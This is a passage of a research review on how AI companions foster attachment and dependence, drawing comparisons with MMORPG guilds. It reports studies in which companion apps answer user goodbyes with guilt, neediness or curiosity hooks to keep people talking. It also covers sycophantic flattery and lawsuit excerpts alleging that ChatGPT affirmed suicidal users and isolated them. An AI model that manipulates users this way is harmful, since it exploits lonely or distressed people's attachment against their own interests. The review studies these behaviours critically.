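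The guild still wanted to win, which helped keep people in it but also caused trouble. Some members found the pace dull. One night a group left without warning for guilds that were advancing faster, and the Knights had to cancel raids. Later BlueFalcon, who had praised the guild's balanced approach, left soon after the others made extra trips to win him a rare weapon. Breezy, who had gone on those trips, was furious. Members can feel that they owe each other their time even when the guild excuses them from raids.

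The study is good evidence of how a group can make it acceptable to stop playing, but weaker evidence that the group reduced anyone's dependence. People who join a relaxed guild after burning out have already decided to cut down, and they might have managed it elsewhere. The researchers had no strict guild for comparison and no record of members' hours before they joined. One member, who had ten characters in the guild, told them he played more than 80 hours a week. Being allowed to miss a raid probably helps people who want an evening off more than someone like him.

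## What virtual worlds predict about dependence on AI companions

An AI companion comes without a guild. Nobody expels its users for missing an evening, but nobody tells them to get their grades up either. Virtual worlds can still help us predict what companions will do to people, provided that we keep track of which conditions the two share. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. In virtual worlds, some people became attached to personas they met regularly and confided in from behind an avatar. Some people who were lonely, stressed or failing at something also became dependent.
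2. People meet AI companions regularly and confide in them without being seen, and they can do so at any hour.
3. So some users of AI companions will probably become attached, and some of the lonely or distressed ones will probably become dependent.

This argument works only if the conditions that virtual worlds share with AI companions helped to cause the attachment. Nobody has isolated the effect of those conditions in virtual worlds, where users also had joint tasks, reputations and other people around them. If guildmates grew close mainly because they needed each other to complete raids, an AI companion that doesn't need its user for anything should produce weaker bonds. We also can't use the argument to estimate how many people will be affected, since people who choose an online game may differ from those who start confiding in a chatbot without planning to.

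### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

De Freitas lists seven features that he expects to strengthen attachment or the urge to give care, and marks which of them objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions have. The table below keeps three of his columns and adds two columns, for a guildmate and a player's own avatar, and the last two rows. These additions are based on the studies of players described earlier. "Yes" includes features that De Freitas considers only partly present.

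| Feature | Pet | Human | AI companion | Guildmate (added) | Own avatar (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person (reciprocal) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Seems to understand feelings (empathetic) | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| There on demand (available) | yes | no | yes | partly | yes |
| Seems to have an inner life (sentient) | yes | yes | yes | yes | to some players |
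| Affirms the person's feelings (validating) | no | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Unlikely to criticise or reject (non-judgmental) | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Makes the person want to look after it | yes | yes | yes | yes | for some players |
| Brings other people along (added) | sometimes | often | rarely | yes | yes |
| A company can change its character (added) | no | no | yes | no | partly |

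Only the AI companion has all seven of De Freitas's features. It answers and seems to understand, as a guildmate does, and it is always there and doesn't reject anyone, like an avatar. Studies of guildmates show how people bond with someone who responds, and studies of avatars show how they bond with something that can't leave, but neither shows what happens when one figure combines these traits. Julia, the chatbot in the TinyMUDs, came closest to combining them, but it understood very little.

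Users won't necessarily bond more strongly with an AI companion that has more features. In online worlds, players became attached to guildmates who were away half the week and complained about the players' healing. Constant availability might deepen a relationship, or it might lead users to take the companion for granted.

The comparison leads to four predictions. Bonds with companions should form even when users don't believe there is a mind behind the persona. Dependence should be most common among distressed or isolated users. Heavy users should spend less time with other people as a result of their use. And because companions lack a guild's norms, obligations and friendships, they should do less than a guild to protect users and connect them with others.

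### Bonds without belief in a mind

World of Warcraft players cared about avatars they didn't think had minds, and Leira missed Julia although she knew Julia was a program. This suggests that users can be attached to an AI companion while denying that it has feelings.

*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Interviewees described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a the combination the paper calls "bounded personhood". Choosing heavy users made it likely that the study would find attached ones, but the prediction from virtual worlds is only that such bonds can form.

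Younger users seem to be similar. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. People felt guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the AI was artificial. A language model judged which posts probably came from teenagers, and nobody checked the writers' ages. The researchers also searched for signs of attachment and distress, so their results can't show how common these feelings are.

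For some people, thinking about how the software works even strengthens the bond. *My Boyfriend is AI* quotes a Reddit user who regularly questions a companion called Wren about its code and the probabilities behind its answers. The user wrote that they fell for Wren because of this openness.

What people believe about a companion may still affect how their bond with it changes the rest of their lives. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the users who most wanted company tended to be the ones who saw Replika as more humanlike and reported more effect on their human relationships. The researchers hadn't assigned anyone to see Replika in a particular way, so something else about these people could explain the pattern.

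This is the best supported of the four predictions. Some users who say that a companion has no feelings may half believe that it does, but it's unlikely that all of them do. Surveys may even undercount people who are attached to a companion they know can't care about them. One questionnaire on intimacy with AI includes the statement "My AI companion cares deeply for me." These users would have to disagree with it, and would score as less intimate.

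### Lonely and distressed users

Among gamers, loneliness and poor self-control often came before problematic play. If the same pattern holds for AI companions, people who are already lonely or distressed would be more likely to become dependent.

Isolated people do seem more inclined to use chatbots for company. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. People with fewer close ties were more likely to say they used chatbots mainly for companionship, and they confided in the chatbots more. But the differences were small. The number of close ties, together with age, gender, relationship status and length of use, explained only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to use them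 this way than people in relationships.

The same survey found that people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall, while those who used them mainly for companionship had lower well-being. The gap was wider among people who confided more. Confiding in a chatbot may do less good than confiding in a person, or people in trouble may have more to confide.

Chat logs that 237 of the users donated make the second explanation very plausible. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Many of these people must have been unhappy before they opened the app. The finding about confiding is also fragile, because it appeared when the researchers used people's stated main reason for using chatbots but not when they classified users by how they described the relationship in their own words.

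To find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, researchers have to survey the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn did this over 12 months with adults in four Western countries (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Of the 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). At any one time, 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions. People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to report more social use four months later. This held for both a single question about emotional isolation and a broader measure of social connection. Loneliness therefore seems to lead people to chatbots, much as it led some adolescents into problematic gaming.

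How close lonely people feel to an AI companion may depend on how they handle closeness in general. *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness* (Ciriello, Gal and Turel, 2026) surveyed 277 companion users, mostly from Replika communities. Lonelier users felt more intimate with their companion if they had an insecure attachment style, meaning that they worry about rejection or avoid closeness. Among securely attached users, the lonelier ones felt less intimate, but this result could be due to chance.

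About 55% of the Replika users in this survey were securely attached, roughly the same share as in the general population, and about a third lived with a partner, which doesn't fit the stereotype of users as loners. Older users felt closer to their companions, and age predicted intimacy more strongly than loneliness did. The survey questioned users only once and couldn't include people who had already lost interest.

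All three studies measured closeness, confiding or frequency of use, and none counted failed attempts to cut down. The Chinese survey of 666 companion users did measure problematic dependence, and reported that loneliness amplified the risk. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that users acknowledged emotional dependence in 9.5% of 1,506 popular posts, but a language model classified the posts and a second model agreed with it only moderately. There is good evidence that lonely people seek out companions, but weaker evidence that they are the ones who can't stop. The prediction is probably right, but researchers still have to test it with a proper measure of dependence.

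### Less time with other people

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, offer the most direct evidence on displacement. Between September 2024 and September 2025 they surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12 months later, on average, 439 of them answered a second survey. (The team's other paper also drew on American Character.AI users, so the two may share participants and shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.)

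Both surveys included six questions about well-being, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. They also measured engagement with chatbots in three ways: how large a part chatbots played in the person's daily life, whether the person used them for companionship, and how much the person confided in them. The second survey added a question about how long people spent with others in person on a typical day.

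People who engaged with chatbots in one way tended to keep doing so and to begin engaging in other ways. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely, a year later, to be confiding in them and to be using them for companionship, whatever their original reason for using them. Many seem to have made the same shift as Vera, who started by asking about dog food. Of the 331 people who kept using chatbots, 173 described the relationship in terms of companionship at first, and 217 did so a year later.

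People who were more engaged at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their answers a year earlier would have predicted. They also spent less time with other people, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. These results held for all three measures of engagement, and also when the researchers excluded people who had stopped using chatbots.

The effects are small, however. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. That difference in time accounted for only 0.02 standard deviations of lower well-being, or roughly three hundredths of a point on a seven-point scale. A few people could still be seriously harmed even though the average effect is small, as with hours of gaming, but the results don't suggest that companions greatly reduce how much most users socialize.

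If the paper's estimates are taken at face value, less time with other people accounts for between a quarter and a third of the link between engagement and lower well-being, though the paper's summary calls it the main explanation. For each measure of engagement, about −0.02 of the link ran through time with others, while −0.05 or −0.06 did not. The larger part wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it is zero.

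A more serious problem is that the first survey didn't ask about time with other people, so Zhang and colleagues can show that the more engaged users had a smaller social life at the end, but not that anyone's social life shrank. Someone who moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The data couldn't distinguish this person from someone who saw friends less because of the chatbot. Engagement at the first survey also didn't predict later well-being by itself. When the researchers simulated chatbot use at earlier points in the year, the link with well-being got weaker the further back they went.

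Participants chose for themselves whether to use companions. Nearly two thirds of the original participants didn't return for the follow-up, mostly because they had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Intensive users were less likely to return, so the study may have missed some of the people most relevant to its question. A statistical correction can only partly make up for that.

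The second survey is also somewhat reassuring about dependence, because about a quarter of those who returned (108 people) had stopped using the chatbots. Users' answers to the first survey sounded more like fondness than dependence. They tended to agree that they would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared (an average of 4.97 out of 7), but on the whole they didn't feel out of touch without them (3.54).

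Folk and Dunn also found some support for displacement. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. But this appeared only on the single question about isolation, and chatbot use didn't predict a decline on the broader and more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution. De Freitas also points out that they had no non-AI comparison, so we can't tell whether people who spent more evenings watching television would have become just as isolated.

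Guingrich and Graziano's trial is the best evidence against displacement, because participants were randomly assigned to use the companion or not. Chatting with Replika made people no lonelier than playing word games did. But the trial required only ten minutes a day, which is unlikely to displace a friendship. Smyth's MMORPG players, by contrast, reported that the game interfered with their social lives.

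Most companion users also spend far less time with their companions than MMORPG players spend in their games. Yee's players averaged 22 hours a week, or more than three hours a day, while Zhang and colleagues' participants typically reported between ten minutes and an hour. An ordinary user's companion therefore can't take as much time away from other people as a raiding schedule can.

An AI companion could displace particular conversations with people even if it takes up little time. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, one in three had taken a serious matter to an AI companion rather than to another person. Ten minutes spent telling an AI about a parent's illness, for example, may replace a talk that would have made a friendship closer. De Freitas suggests that people may also give the AI care they would have given to others. If so, guilt about leaving a companion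 should predict withdrawal from other people better than hours of use do, though nobody has tested this yet.

Some users say that the effect goes the other way. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, several participants said that talking to the companion gave them an emotional release and made them better company for other people. One participant's husband had once asked for the AI relationship to stop, and the participant explained to him how important the companion was and that they loved it. The same person could tell both kinds of story, and we can't learn how one member of a couple sees the situation by interviewing only the other.

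It is plausible but unproven that AI companions displace time with people, and the average effect appears small. The evidence was better for MMORPGs, where at least one experiment had shown displacement. A comparable experiment could ask some heavy companion users, chosen at random, to halve their use for two months, and measure whether they spend more time with people or watch more films instead.

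### Doing without a guild

A recent Canadian trial tested texting without a guild or shared task. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes how Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues randomly divided 296 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. In one group, each student texted daily with another first-year student they didn't know. Another group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to listen, check in and validate feelings as a caring friend would. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

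Only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal, although students reported less negative mood after chatting than after writing.

In the messages, Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks the missing element in AI companionship may be the chance to give support in return, which makes people feel that they matter. This fits what Nardi saw in World of Warcraft, where a stranger could thank her for keeping him alive. The chance to give support could also explain why students with human partners were the most likely to keep up the routine after the study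 ended.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) seems to contradict this. It reports De Freitas's experiments, in which a companion reduced loneliness about as much as a human stranger did. Those experiments measured how lonely people felt around the time of a conversation, while Li's team measured loneliness before the trial and again on day 15. A companion could easily help someone through a bad evening without making them any less lonely by the end of the month.

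Li's trial isn't a perfect comparison between people and AI. The human partners had met briefly, and it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations, which many users would consider essential in a companion. First-year students are also surrounded by potential friends, and each human partner might have led to other friendships. Dunn says companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who may otherwise have no one to talk to.

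Zhang and colleagues' Nature Human Behaviour paper gives some reason to doubt that AI companions make up for a lack of friends. People with few close ties had lower well-being, and using chatbots for companionship did not noticeably reduce that disadvantage. The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show how they would have felt without the chatbot.

Companions can also become less supportive as people expect more of them. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) reports that many users valued a companion as a safe place to confide, but some felt misunderstood once the relationship became more intense. One user said their companion didn't understand them fully "like a real person would". In a guild, someone who feels misunderstood by one member can turn to another.

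Li's trial supports one part of the prediction, that companions connect people less than other people do, at least for students over two weeks. The other part, that users are less protected against dependence without a guild, is harder to judge because no study has compared companion users with members of a guild such as the Knights of Good, who tried to keep raiding from taking over their lives. The lack of a guild could also help, because nobody is waiting for a companion user to log in. Marek, the imagined healer who plays out of duty, would have no reason to keep visiting a chatbot he found dull.

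### Forums for people with AI companions

An online forum is probably the closest thing companion users have to a guild. *My Boyfriend is AI* studied a Reddit community that had more than 27,000 members in 2025. Like the officers of Scarlet Raven, the community's moderators enforce rules about how members behave. Members must be adults, and outside certain threads their posts must be at least 95% human-written. They may not discuss politics or whether AI is conscious. The moderators say that talk of AI sentience tends to derail a community meant for mutual support.

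The ban on discussing consciousness may stop members from persuading one another that their companions secretly love them, but it also makes it harder to give the kind of warning that TinyMUD players gave newcomers about Julia.

Forums also bring users into contact with people who don't find them ridiculous. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* said that belonging to a community made them feel less alone, and that they could talk there without being judged by ordinary social norms. This matters because many hide their relationships from family and friends. In virtual worlds, witnesses made it easier for people to treat a relationship as real, and forum members play a similar role when they congratulate each other on an anniversary or admire a picture of someone's AI partner.

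Much of the conversation in companion communities is more practical. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used three language models to classify 5,504 posts from eight of these communities. Only 45% concerned the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search terms included "soulmate" and "can't live without". In 970 posts (18%), the writer discussed their own bot and focused mainly on the relationship itself. Posts about bots in general were most often technical. The percentages are approximate because the models often disagreed about how to classify a post.

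That mixture is closer to guild chat than it seems. Most messages in Scarlet Raven's shared channel were jokes or talk about the game, but people still got to know each other. Helping a stranger restore a companion's memory might start a friendship much as helping a stranger kill monsters did. Fabes counted posts, not friendships, so we don't know how often this happens.

A bigger difference is what members help each other do. Scarlet Raven's members told Kel that school came first and that they would be there when he came back. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, experienced members write guides to keeping a companion's personality stable, including instructions designed to get around a chatbot's limits on emotional attachment. These guides can help someone who has just lost a companion to an update, but they are not much help to someone who wants to stop. Members may well advise each other to take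 breaks too, but none of these studies measured how often they do.

In the community's posts, 25.4% described a clear benefit to the writer's life and 3.0% described net harm. However, these were the forum's top-ranked posts, and members who feel worse off may keep quiet or leave. The researchers also couldn't compare members with similar users who had never joined, so the figures don't show whether the forum itself helped anyone.

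Forums can therefore replace some of a guild's company and sympathy, but probably little of its supervision. Guildmates play together, so they can see when somebody is online every night until three in the morning, whereas forum members know only what a user chooses to post. Someone whose conversations with a companion have grown from one hour a night to five can keep posting cheerful pictures of the two of them without anyone there knowing about the change.

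## AI behaviours that deepen unhealthy attachment

Researchers can test how an AI companion's behaviour affects attachment by giving thousands of people the same chatbot and changing only how it behaves. They couldn't do this with the guild Scarlet Raven, for example by giving half its members a warmer leader and seeing who began staying up too late. Chatbot experiments have tested relationship-seeking in general and replies that discourage people from leaving. The evidence on mirroring, flattery and claims of feeling is thinner, partly because chatbots tend to do all three at once.

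### How a steering vector works

Kirk and colleagues treated relationship-seeking as a package that included humour, a distinct personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of personal investment in the user.

The simplest way to produce this behaviour would be to describe it in the chatbot's instructions, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal calculations while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The method had three steps:

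1. Language models wrote thousands of example conversations, pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message.
2. From these pairs, the researchers trained another list of numbers, the vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the avoiding reply less likely. Subtracting it did the reverse.
3. During conversations, they multiplied the vector by a chosen number, λ, before adding it: new activations = original activations + λ × vector.

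The model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual at λ = 0, is very warm and personal at +1, and is cold and formal at −1. Nothing the user types can change λ. In a pilot study with 297 people, the chatbot seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed almost as coherent.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

The main experiment enrolled 2,028 British adults in spring 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

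Most of the results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones, so they show the effect of a warm chatbot relative to a deliberately aloof one. To measure separation distress, participants rated their agreement once a week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." On a scale from 0 to 100, people with a warm version scored 6.04 points higher. They also scored 10.34 points higher on feeling understood and 5.83 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one session, warmth made no difference to that inclination a month later.

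Participants enjoyed talking to the warm chatbots less over the same month. In the first session, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and had also grown to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

Separation distress rose during the month in every group, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Some people may have been sorry that a pleasant, paid routine was ending. But that can't explain why people with warm versions were sadder, since the versions were assigned at random.

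The researchers also measured attachment through behaviour, the only measure that didn't rely on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either spend unpaid time saying goodbye or leave at once. Of those who had used the chatbot for a month, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. The moderately warm version got the most goodbyes, but so many people also said goodbye to the coldest version that warm and cold versions did not differ on average. These results support an effect of warmth less strongly than the questionnaires did.

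Four weeks of conversations with warm versions of the AI did not discernibly improve people's psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. The conversations didn't make people lonelier or more depressed either, which is partly reassuring. Warm versions put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank with repetition. Conversations on emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than policy debates, by 0.06 standard deviations.

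Attachment, engagingness and the wish for future companionship all peaked when the AI's warmth was set to about λ = 0.5, and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. An AI that claims to have had a childhood may put off someone who would have welcomed a joke. The finding also means a company can't assume its chatbot is safe just because users don't find it clingy.

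Memory had almost no effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed when a version had it. This is surprising, given how upset users of AI companions are when an update erases a shared history. One reason may be that people thought the warm versions remembered them better than the cold ones did, even when the versions had no memory. A month of short conversations may also be too little history to miss, whereas Andrea had known Xander for much longer before an update changed it.

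### Wanting it more while liking it less

Averages can hide people who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated two trends for each person. "Liking" was how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and "wanting" was the weekly rating of sadness. The directions of the two trends gave four profiles:

| | Wanted it more over time | Wanted it less over time |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more over time** | 45.2% (aligned engagement) | 13.8% (satiation) |
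| **Liked it less over time** | 23.0% (signs of dependency) | 18.1% (aligned disengagement) |

The 23.0% are the worrying group, because wanting and liking also come apart in addiction. To show how much the chatbot's behaviour contributed, Kirk and colleagues calculated the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

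number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected among exposed people − share affected among the others)

Relationship-seeking had a number needed to harm of 23. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 21 in 100 people with a cold version fitted the dependency profile, and about 25 in 100 with a warm one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (1 ÷ 0.043 ≈ 23). Emotional conversation, compared with policy debate, also had a number needed to harm of 23.

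Users of AI companions usually have both risk factors, a warm AI and emotional conversation. Roughly 27% of people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version had the harmful outcome, compared with roughly 18% of those who debated policy with a cold version. That difference of about 9 points gives a number needed to harm of 11. It is almost the same as the sum of the two separate effects, so the risks from warmth and emotional conversation seem to add rather than multiply.

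These numbers are easy to misread. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot also fitted the profile, so a warm manner can't have caused most of the cases. The evidence for relationship-seeking alone is also fairly weak. It comes from a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.025, and an ordinary two-sided test would put it right at the usual threshold of 0.05. (The combined result is much firmer, at 0.002.)

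"Dependency" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. The profile depends on the direction of each trend, so it could include someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly. It doesn't show that anyone tried to stop and failed, or neglected other people. Of the three signs of unhealthy attachment, the profile is closest to persistence without benefit, but someone can like a chatbot less than before and still benefit from it.

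The participants were members of the general public who were paid to talk to an AI. Isolated people who seek a companion might react more strongly, and the experiment's four weeks are short compared with the years some users spend with one. Llama-3.1-70B was also far smaller than the leading models of its time, and today's models are much more capable. A more fluent chatbot might take longer to become dull, which could delay the split between liking and wanting or deepen the attachment. The experiment remains the best evidence that relationship-seeking causes attachment, but the size of the effect could be different for a lonely person using a current model.

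### Guilt and curiosity at the goodbye

Many users say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections of chats, and more often in longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user has decided to leave, which gives the chatbot a chance to change their mind.

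To test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding them back. The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

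The companions made these appeals in new conversations, with no earlier history with the user. The companies may not have written the lines, though. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters, and a character from a romantic drama may grab the user's wrist because that is common in the genre. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, comes from instructions or is unintended.

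They then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a prepared goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the two:

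| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Complaint at not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

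All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. The promise of one more thing worked best by far, and the paper's headline claim that manipulation can increase engagement up to 14 times comes from that tactic. It worked by making people curious, whereas the other replies mainly made them angry, and they stayed just long enough to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect of any tactic. In a later Reddit discussion of the study, one participant said the chatbot had been "suddenly possessive and clingy".

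The extra time averaged at most about a minute and a half, and participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not for reasons of their own. The experiments show that a chatbot can briefly override a decision to leave. If this happened every night, it could contribute to loss of control, but the researchers measured only how long people stayed on one occasion. They didn't test whether anyone became more attached.

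### Whether needy goodbyes exploit caregiving

De Freitas has since proposed that needy goodbyes act on users' caregiving system. He thinks this makes it harder for an attached user to leave, because they would be both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need them. He calls this "caregiving-system capture". He thinks it may affect older people who have lost the family or pets they used to look after, and teenagers, whose impulse control is still developing.

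His own experiments give the idea little support so far. "I exist solely for you" is the plainest appeal to caregiving in the table, yet it kept people no longer than "You're leaving already?" Guilt didn't account for the effect of any reply. Politeness seems to have mattered more. Of the people who wrote back after the plea, 54% answered courteously. One who had already repeated that they were leaving told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". That could be concern for the chatbot, but it could also be ordinary politeness.

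The experiments were not a fair test of the theory, though, because few people feel responsible for somebody they met 15 minutes ago. A follow-up compared 5-minute with 15-minute conversations and found no difference, but it used only the curiosity hook, which doesn't depend on caring about the chatbot. De Freitas predicts that needy appeals will work better on people who are already attached, which is plausible but untested.

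Guilds also keep people playing by needing them. But when a raid leader says the group can't start without its healer, this is usually true, and the healer can ask someone to fill in. An AI companion that begs its user to stay has no known need for the user to meet, and nobody else can take over for the evening. Users who feel responsible for it can act on that feeling only by continuing to talk.

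### Mirroring the user

A chatbot mirrors its user when it adopts their mood, opinions or degree of openness. This can make people feel understood, but it could also keep them in a bad mood that a friend would have tried to lift, for example by suggesting a walk.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. In text conversations, the chatbot revealed about as much about itself as the user did. At average levels of use, text users were also slightly more emotionally dependent at the end than people who used either voice. The researchers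 suggest that this mirroring of self-disclosure may be the reason, but the trial did not test it separately, and text differs from voice in many other ways, such as being easier to use privately around other people.

The trial also suggests that a more humanlike chatbot is not always riskier. The engaging voice was warmer than the neutral one, but people who used it did not become more dependent. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less time spent with other people and more problematic use than text. An unresponsive chatbot may also have drawbacks. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

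Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent. This doesn't show that longer use caused either outcome, because participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming dependent would naturally talk for longer. The study also had no comparison group that went without AI, and most people showed hardly any dependence, with an average of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

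The two trials seem to disagree about conversation topics. Fang and colleagues' participants became slightly less dependent when they were given personal topics than when they could choose their own, while Kirk and colleagues' participants relied on the chatbot more after emotional topics than after policy debates. The different comparison groups may explain this. People who choose their own topics can talk about whatever is troubling them that day, and they may get more attached to a chatbot that helps with it than to one that asks what they are grateful for.

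There is better evidence that people like a chatbot that resembles them. UX Magazine's *your users know its a machine* describes three experiments by Santiago Castiello and colleagues, with about 100 participants each. People chatted briefly with two versions of a GPT-4 model that had different personalities, and tended to feel closer to the one more like themselves. The similarity was in lasting traits rather than passing moods, and feeling closer to a chatbot after a short chat falls far short of depending on it.

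Companions also go along with what users do to them. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of users' sudden turns to sexual or violent language, and with about 45% of turns to harassment. Users nearly always started these exchanges. Many of them were probably adults who wanted that kind of scene, so playing along isn't necessarily harmful, but it means a user can treat a companion in ways that would end a friendship and still talk to it the next day as if nothing had happened.

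### Flattery and claims of feeling

AI researchers call it "sycophancy" when a model tells users what they want to hear, such as by praising them or agreeing when they are wrong. Sycophancy could deepen attachment by making other people seem critical in comparison. Kirk and colleagues found that their steering vector raised sycophancy as well as warmth. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score was 36.9% at λ = −1.5 and 88.6% at λ = 1.5. They used a narrower range of λ with participants, but people with a warm version probably still got more agreement, and the experiment can't show how much of their attachment was due to it.

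A 2025 paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Kirk and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were keener to use it again. Flattery could therefore strengthen a person's bond with an AI while weakening their bond with someone else, though this is not the same as dependence.

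Some of the most troubling examples come from lawsuits against OpenAI over the suicides of ChatGPT users. The families claim that the chatbot encouraged the deaths and isolated the users from people who could have helped. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines excerpts from the complaints and finds that ChatGPT combined affirmation and declarations of care with assurances that it was present, listening and watching, such as "I'm here. I see all of it." The paper compares some of these exchanges to an online groomer talking to a child, and suggests that the model may have learned the pattern from its training data. The excerpts show ChatGPT combining flattery with claims of presence when users most needed someone else to step in, but lawyers chose the excerpts to support their case, so they can't show how often ChatGPT talks like this or what caused the deaths.

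An AI that claims to have feelings gives users a reason to think their affection is mutual. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a month with a warm version made AI seem 11.01 points more conscious and raised the belief that AI really is conscious by 4.93 points. A single session did not change that belief. But simulated emotion was only one of the warm version's features, and World of Warcraft players grew attached to avatars without believing the avatars had minds. A change in belief may therefore accompany attachment without causing it.

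Fang and colleagues measured two beliefs about ChatGPT's empathy separately. Users who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it, while those who thought it recognised their distress and was concerned about it spent more time with other people. These associations were small, came from an exploratory analysis and don't establish causation. Researchers could test for a causal effect by comparing two equally kind chatbots, one that tells a user their day sounds awful and another that says it hurts to hear about it.

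### Warning signs in real conversations

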